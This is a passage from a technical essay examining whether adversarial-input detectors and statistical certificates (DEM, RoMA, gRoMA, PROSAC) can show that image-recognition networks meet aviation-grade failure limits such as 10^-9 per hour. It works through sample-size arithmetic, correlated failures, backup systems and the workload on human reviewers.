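Suppose a landing system acts on a label only when ten frames in a row agree, and an attacker's pattern is visible in all ten. If the detector missed each frame independently with probability 1%, it would miss all ten with probability $10^{-20}$. If it always missed either all ten or none, the probability would be 1%. An attacker will try to get close to 1% by designing a pattern that works from many angles and distances. The printed images that Kurakin and colleagues photographed with a phone suggest that some alterations survive such changes. Requiring frames to agree is therefore a good way to suppress random errors, but it is much less reliable against an attack.

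If one wrong frame is enough to cause harm, the risk is lower when the detector's misses are correlated across frames. With a 1% miss rate per frame and independent misses, an attacker who has 100 frames gets at least one past the detector 63% of the time. With fully correlated misses, this happens 1% of the time. The miss rate per frame is therefore not enough to determine the risk, and a designer would have to measure misses per encounter.

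Correlated frames also contain less evidence than their number suggests. If each scene has $k$ frames and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, a million frames are worth about 20,000.

### DEM and the aerospace requirement

In their introduction, Katz and colleagues write that for some classes DEM's success rates "are sufficiently high to meet the aerospace regulatory requirements". Later they conclude that their results, "as a whole, do not meet the aerospace certification standards". Both statements can be true, since some classes could pass while others fail. But the only numerical limit they mention is $10^{-9}$ per operational hour, and they never convert a recall into failures per hour.

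DEM did best on images that the ResNet network labelled as frogs, where it caught 99% of 452 adversarial images. Given the rounding, it missed between three and six of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 2% or 3%. Even if DEM had caught all 452, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 0.7%. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in 452 independent trials is $(1-m)^{452}$, which falls to 5% when $m$ is about 0.7%.

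With one decision a second and every input under attack, a miss rate of 0.7% means about 24 misses an hour. If each miss could be catastrophic, that rate is 24 billion times the limit for catastrophic failures. It is also 24,000 times the limit of $10^{-3}$ per hour for minor failure conditions, the loosest in aviation.

The evidence is even weaker than this, because the 452 images are probably not independent. The ResNet evaluation used 4,109 adversarial images but only 1,770 genuine ones, so many of the adversarial images are presumably different alterations of the same photograph. Frogs also had the best result of the ten classes, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

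DEM's settings depend on the label that the network assigns, so an attacker who can choose which wrong label the network assigns will pick one that DEM protects badly, not "frog". For ResNet that would be "horse", where DEM missed 12% of the attacks in the test. The operator could trust DEM only for well-protected labels and send every other image to a person, but the system would then handle only images labelled "frog" by itself, which would limit its usefulness.

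Katz and colleagues also say that DEM calculates the probability that the network has misclassified a particular input. DEM measures the share of random neighbours that keep the input's label, which is a different quantity. Even if the two were equal, a sample of 1,000 neighbours would be too small to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in ten thousand.

### How much testing one in a billion needs

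Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$, or approximately $e^{-np}$. To be 99% confident that $p$ is below $10^{-9}$, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a system with $p = 10^{-9}$ would have had at most a 1% chance of passing:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{10^{-9}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{9}$$

A single failure raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion trials. If a trial is an hour of operation, the numbers for aviation's four limits are:

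| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one system | With 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ (minor) | 4,600 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| $10^{-5}$ (major) | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| $10^{-7}$ (hazardous) | 46 million | 5,300 years | 5 years |
| $10^{-9}$ (catastrophic) | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Counting decisions instead of hours does not shorten the test. At one decision a second, the limit per decision is 3,600 times as strict, so the test needs 3,600 times as many trials.

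Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA uses to limit the error of an average, is far more demanding. To guarantee with 99% confidence that a measured failure rate is at most $t$ below the true one, it requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

With $t = 10^{-9}$, this is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ trials, 500 million times as many as the direct calculation requires. The inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it does not use the fact that failures are rare.

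The main obstacle to running 4.6 billion trials is finding that many independent, realistic images with known correct labels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and altering each of them 77,000 times would not produce 4.6 billion independent trials. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Katz and colleagues report that DEM takes less than 0.003 seconds per image on a laptop, so one laptop could process 4.6 billion images in about 160 days.

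Engineers had the same problem with ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. At ten inputs a second, this allows a failure probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. Ten copies of a system that just met this limit, running continuously, would take an average of 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

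Developers could also try to extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program at normal speed.

However, Butler and Finelli found that the test becomes feasible if a system receives very few inputs and a tester can run each one quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, it would take 16 days. A network that makes one decision per landing comes closer to these conditions than one that runs continuously. For five-hour flights, the limit is $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per landing, so the tester needs about 920 million independent landings. It may be possible to simulate them, but then the result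 depends on how faithful the simulator is.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. Suppose that before testing, the tester considers all failure rates $\lambda$ equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $s$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\; t\,e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

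After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance of getting through another thousand without one. A tester who believes the failure rate is $10^{-9}$ after a few thousand hours of testing must have been nearly convinced of it beforehand, for other reasons.

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, estimated that checking a model's safety by measuring its accuracy would take millions of samples under even the weakest safety-critical rules, and many billions for life-and-death uses. Developers would have to repeat the test after every change to the software. Meyers also surveyed attacks and defences for image recognition and concluded that no known model was safe by international standards.

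None of these calculations covers a new kind of attack. Even if a detector caught 4.6 billion PGD attacks in a row, the tester would know very little about how well it would catch attacks made with a new method.

### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

RoMA avoids enormous samples by fitting a normal distribution to the network's confidence scores under random noise and using its tail to estimate the probability of rare events. If the scores are normal, 1,000 samples are usually enough to estimate a probability of $10^{-9}$ to within a factor of about five. That probability corresponds to a threshold about six standard deviations above the mean, and with 1,000 samples the estimate of that distance has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations.

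The result therefore depends entirely on the shape of the tail, which a sample of 1,000 can't confirm. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to models of software reliability. Experiments can test a model at ordinary failure rates, but a model that passes may still be wrong for extremely rare failures, and nobody can run the experiment that would reveal the error.

Levy and Perl suggest two ways to proceed when the scores fail the test for normality. One is exhaustive counting, which is far too slow for large networks. The other is to narrow the set of disturbances until the scores look normal, and to certify the network only for that narrower set. This is honest if the certificate lists the excluded disturbances. But a developer who tries one set after another will eventually find one that passes by chance, so the test needs a correction for the number of attempts. The excluded disturbances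 may also be the ones most likely to cause trouble.

### A certificate in two stages

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed to turn RoMA and gRoMA into a regulatory procedure. In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and defines the disturbances that the system must withstand. In the second, the developer estimates the system's failure rate under those disturbances and computes an upper bound on it. The system passes if the bound is at most $\delta$.

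They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. An engineer can't derive the right number from the system, so someone with authority has to choose it and defend it in public. Having an explicit number is a real improvement on rules such as Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "appropriate" robustness without giving a number. The certificate would also be falsifiable, since anyone with access to the system could repeat the test. The developer would have to repeat it after a material update.

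The second stage runs into the arithmetic above. Levy and Perl use a car's automatic emergency braking as their example and set $\delta$ at $10^{-9}$ per hour of operation. They divide this budget among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. With $\omega_i$ for how often the car meets disturbance $i$, the system must satisfy

$$\sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{disturbance } i) \le \delta$$

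The developer then samples images of pedestrians, runs RoMA on each and uses Hoeffding's inequality to obtain the upper bound.

Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, for instance for $\delta = 10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result, which is the $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ derived above. Each trial here is a separate image of a pedestrian. With no sign of failure on any image, the upper bound would be 15% after 100 images and 0.15% after a million. They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that developers may have to abandon networks that are safe enough. A sharper method would need fewer images, but still billions if it made no assumptions about the distribution.

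The formula also mixes units, because the limit is per hour while RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight in the formula is 1. If the camera takes ten images a second and every wrong label counts as a failure, the probability per image must be below $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$, even if the whole limit is allotted to noise.

The braking example contains no measurements. Levy and Perl name no particular network and report no sample size or estimated failure rate, although they describe the example in their conclusion as producing "a concrete, auditable certificate". They call it a proof of concept and list certifying a real system as future work.

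The procedure has two exclusions that matter more than the missing data. It samples only images that the network already labels correctly, so a network that overlooks one pedestrian in a hundred under perfect conditions could still pass. Like RoMA itself, it also leaves out malicious attacks. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, the kind that adversarial-input detectors exist to address, and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

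### A certificate for a stated attack

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does include an attacker. Its certificate covers one attack method, with a fixed distance measure and a fixed limit on the size of the change. The certificate has to hold for every setting the attacker may choose from a list, such as the number and size of the steps. This addresses a weakness of many detector tests, which use a single setting.

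The adversarial risk $R_\lambda$ is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly until the attack, run with setting $\lambda$, makes it fail. The null hypothesis is that this risk exceeds a limit $\alpha$ for at least one setting. For each setting, the tester attacks $n$ images and records the share $\hat R_\lambda$ of successes. If this share is below $\alpha$, the p-value is

$$p(\lambda) = \min\left\{ e^{-n\,d(\hat R_\lambda,\,\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R_\lambda \rceil\big] \right\}$$

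$$d(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Both terms are upper limits on the chance of seeing so few successes if the true risk were $\alpha$. The tester takes the largest p-value over all settings and certifies the model if that value is no higher than $\zeta$, the accepted chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe model. Since every setting requires a new round of attacks, Feng and colleagues use an optimisation method to search for the setting with the largest p-value, and tighten the threshold to allow for errors in the search.

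One study tested nine image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images, with $\alpha$ at 10% and $\zeta$ at 5%. A model could pass if the worst setting succeeded on no more than about 80 images. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and models trained on attacks did better than those that weren't.

One could extend the method to a network with a detector by counting an attack as successful only if it fools the network and gets past the detector. This would give a valid bound on the risk of the combined system, but the bound would be far above $10^{-9}$. If no attack succeeds, the p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so with 1,000 images the lowest risk that PROSAC can certify at $\zeta = 5\%$ is about 0.3%. Certifying a risk of $10^{-9}$ takes 3 billion images, or 4.6 billion at $\zeta = 1\%$, the same number as before.

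PROSAC's certificate also doesn't cover other attack methods or larger changes to the input. Feng and colleagues fix the size of the change because nobody could control the risk if an attacker could make changes of any size. A regulator can use PROSAC as a test if it is willing to accept a limit of a few per cent against a named attack.

### Backing the network up with a different system

Aircraft designers rarely rely on a single component to reach a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. If a network with a detector gives wrong guidance once per 100,000 hours, and a radar-based system fails to correct it one time in 10,000, the combination meets the limit, provided the failures are independent.

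Butler and Finelli show how much depends on that condition. They consider three versions of a program that vote on the answer, each with a failure probability of $p = 10^{-6}$ per run. The system fails if at least two versions fail together. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about $3p^2$ per run, or $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour at one run a second. Without independence, it could be up to about 1% per hour.

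Testing can't show which figure is right. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in $10^{10}$ hours. Even if they actually failed together once in $10^7$ hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Independence can be tested when joint failures are common enough to observe. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together so much more often than independence predicts that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

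Those joint failures were accidental, but an attacker causes them on purpose, and attacks often transfer from one network to another. The detector should also get little credit as an independent layer, because an attacker who knows about it searches for inputs on which both the network and the detector fail.

A backup that works on a different physical principle is more promising, because an attacker has to deceive, say, a camera and a radar at the same time. It also helps if the backup is so simple that engineers can be 99.99% sure, through proof or inspection, that it has no design faults. A design fault can then cause a joint failure only if the network fails and the backup is faulty. Whether the backup is faulty does not depend on the input, so engineers can multiply the two probabilities without assuming that the systems fail on different inputs. If the network fails once in 100,000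 demands, the result is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-9}$ per demand.

Hardware faults in the backup need their own analysis, and an attacker can push the first factor up to 1. But this argument at least relies on a judgment that engineers know how to support. The argument doesn't work for a neural detector, which is known to be imperfect. In such a design, the safety case depends mostly on the backup, and the detector triggers the switch to it.

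### Less critical uses

Testing can show whether a system meets much looser limits. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such numbers, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The table of test hours supports the view that quantification is sometimes possible, since a thousand copies of a system could demonstrate a failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour in under three weeks if their inputs were independent and realistic.

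Attacks remain a problem even here. If a detector misses 1% of adversarial inputs and every miss causes the failure, a limit of $10^{-3}$ failures per hour allows one adversarial input every ten hours, and a limit of $10^{-5}$ allows one every 1,000 hours. A system may stay within these rates if few people have a reason to attack it, or if its operator can cut off an attacker after the first flag, but a camera that anyone can hold a printed pattern up to may not.

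Katz and colleagues note that earlier work on certifying neural networks aimed at software levels D and C, for minor and major failure conditions, and they hope DEM will help reach level A. But software levels have no assigned failure rates, so better recall alone would not move a network from one level to the next.

### The load on human reviewers

DEM is meant to spare experts from checking every image, but in its test it flagged an average of 27% of the genuine ones. At one image a second, that is about 970 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.7 seconds. A reviewer who needs five seconds per image could not keep up. The number would be a manageable 36 an hour for ResNet frogs, but about 1,760 for cats. In a video, false alarms would come in clusters, so a reviewer could often dismiss several seconds of frames at once.

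Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer misjudges a share $u$ of the flagged adversarial images, the share of attacks that succeed is

$$m + (1-m)\,u$$

If $u$ is one in 1,000, the system would fail on one in 1,000 attacks even with a perfect detector. The reviewer would also misjudge about one of the 970 genuine images falsely flagged each hour, all of which the network had labelled correctly. When attacks are rare, the detector could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

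The assumed error rate of one in 1,000 may be too low for a human reviewer. People can usually read adversarial images without trouble, but a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms is likely to start approving the network's label without looking closely. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who oversee fast automated systems are prone to this automation bias. They prefer to place the burden of proof on the developer before the system enters service.

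During a landing there may be no time for a review, so the system would need an automatic response, such as abandoning the approach. If an approach contains 20 distinct scenes and the detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the aircraft would abandon 18% of its landings even without an attack.
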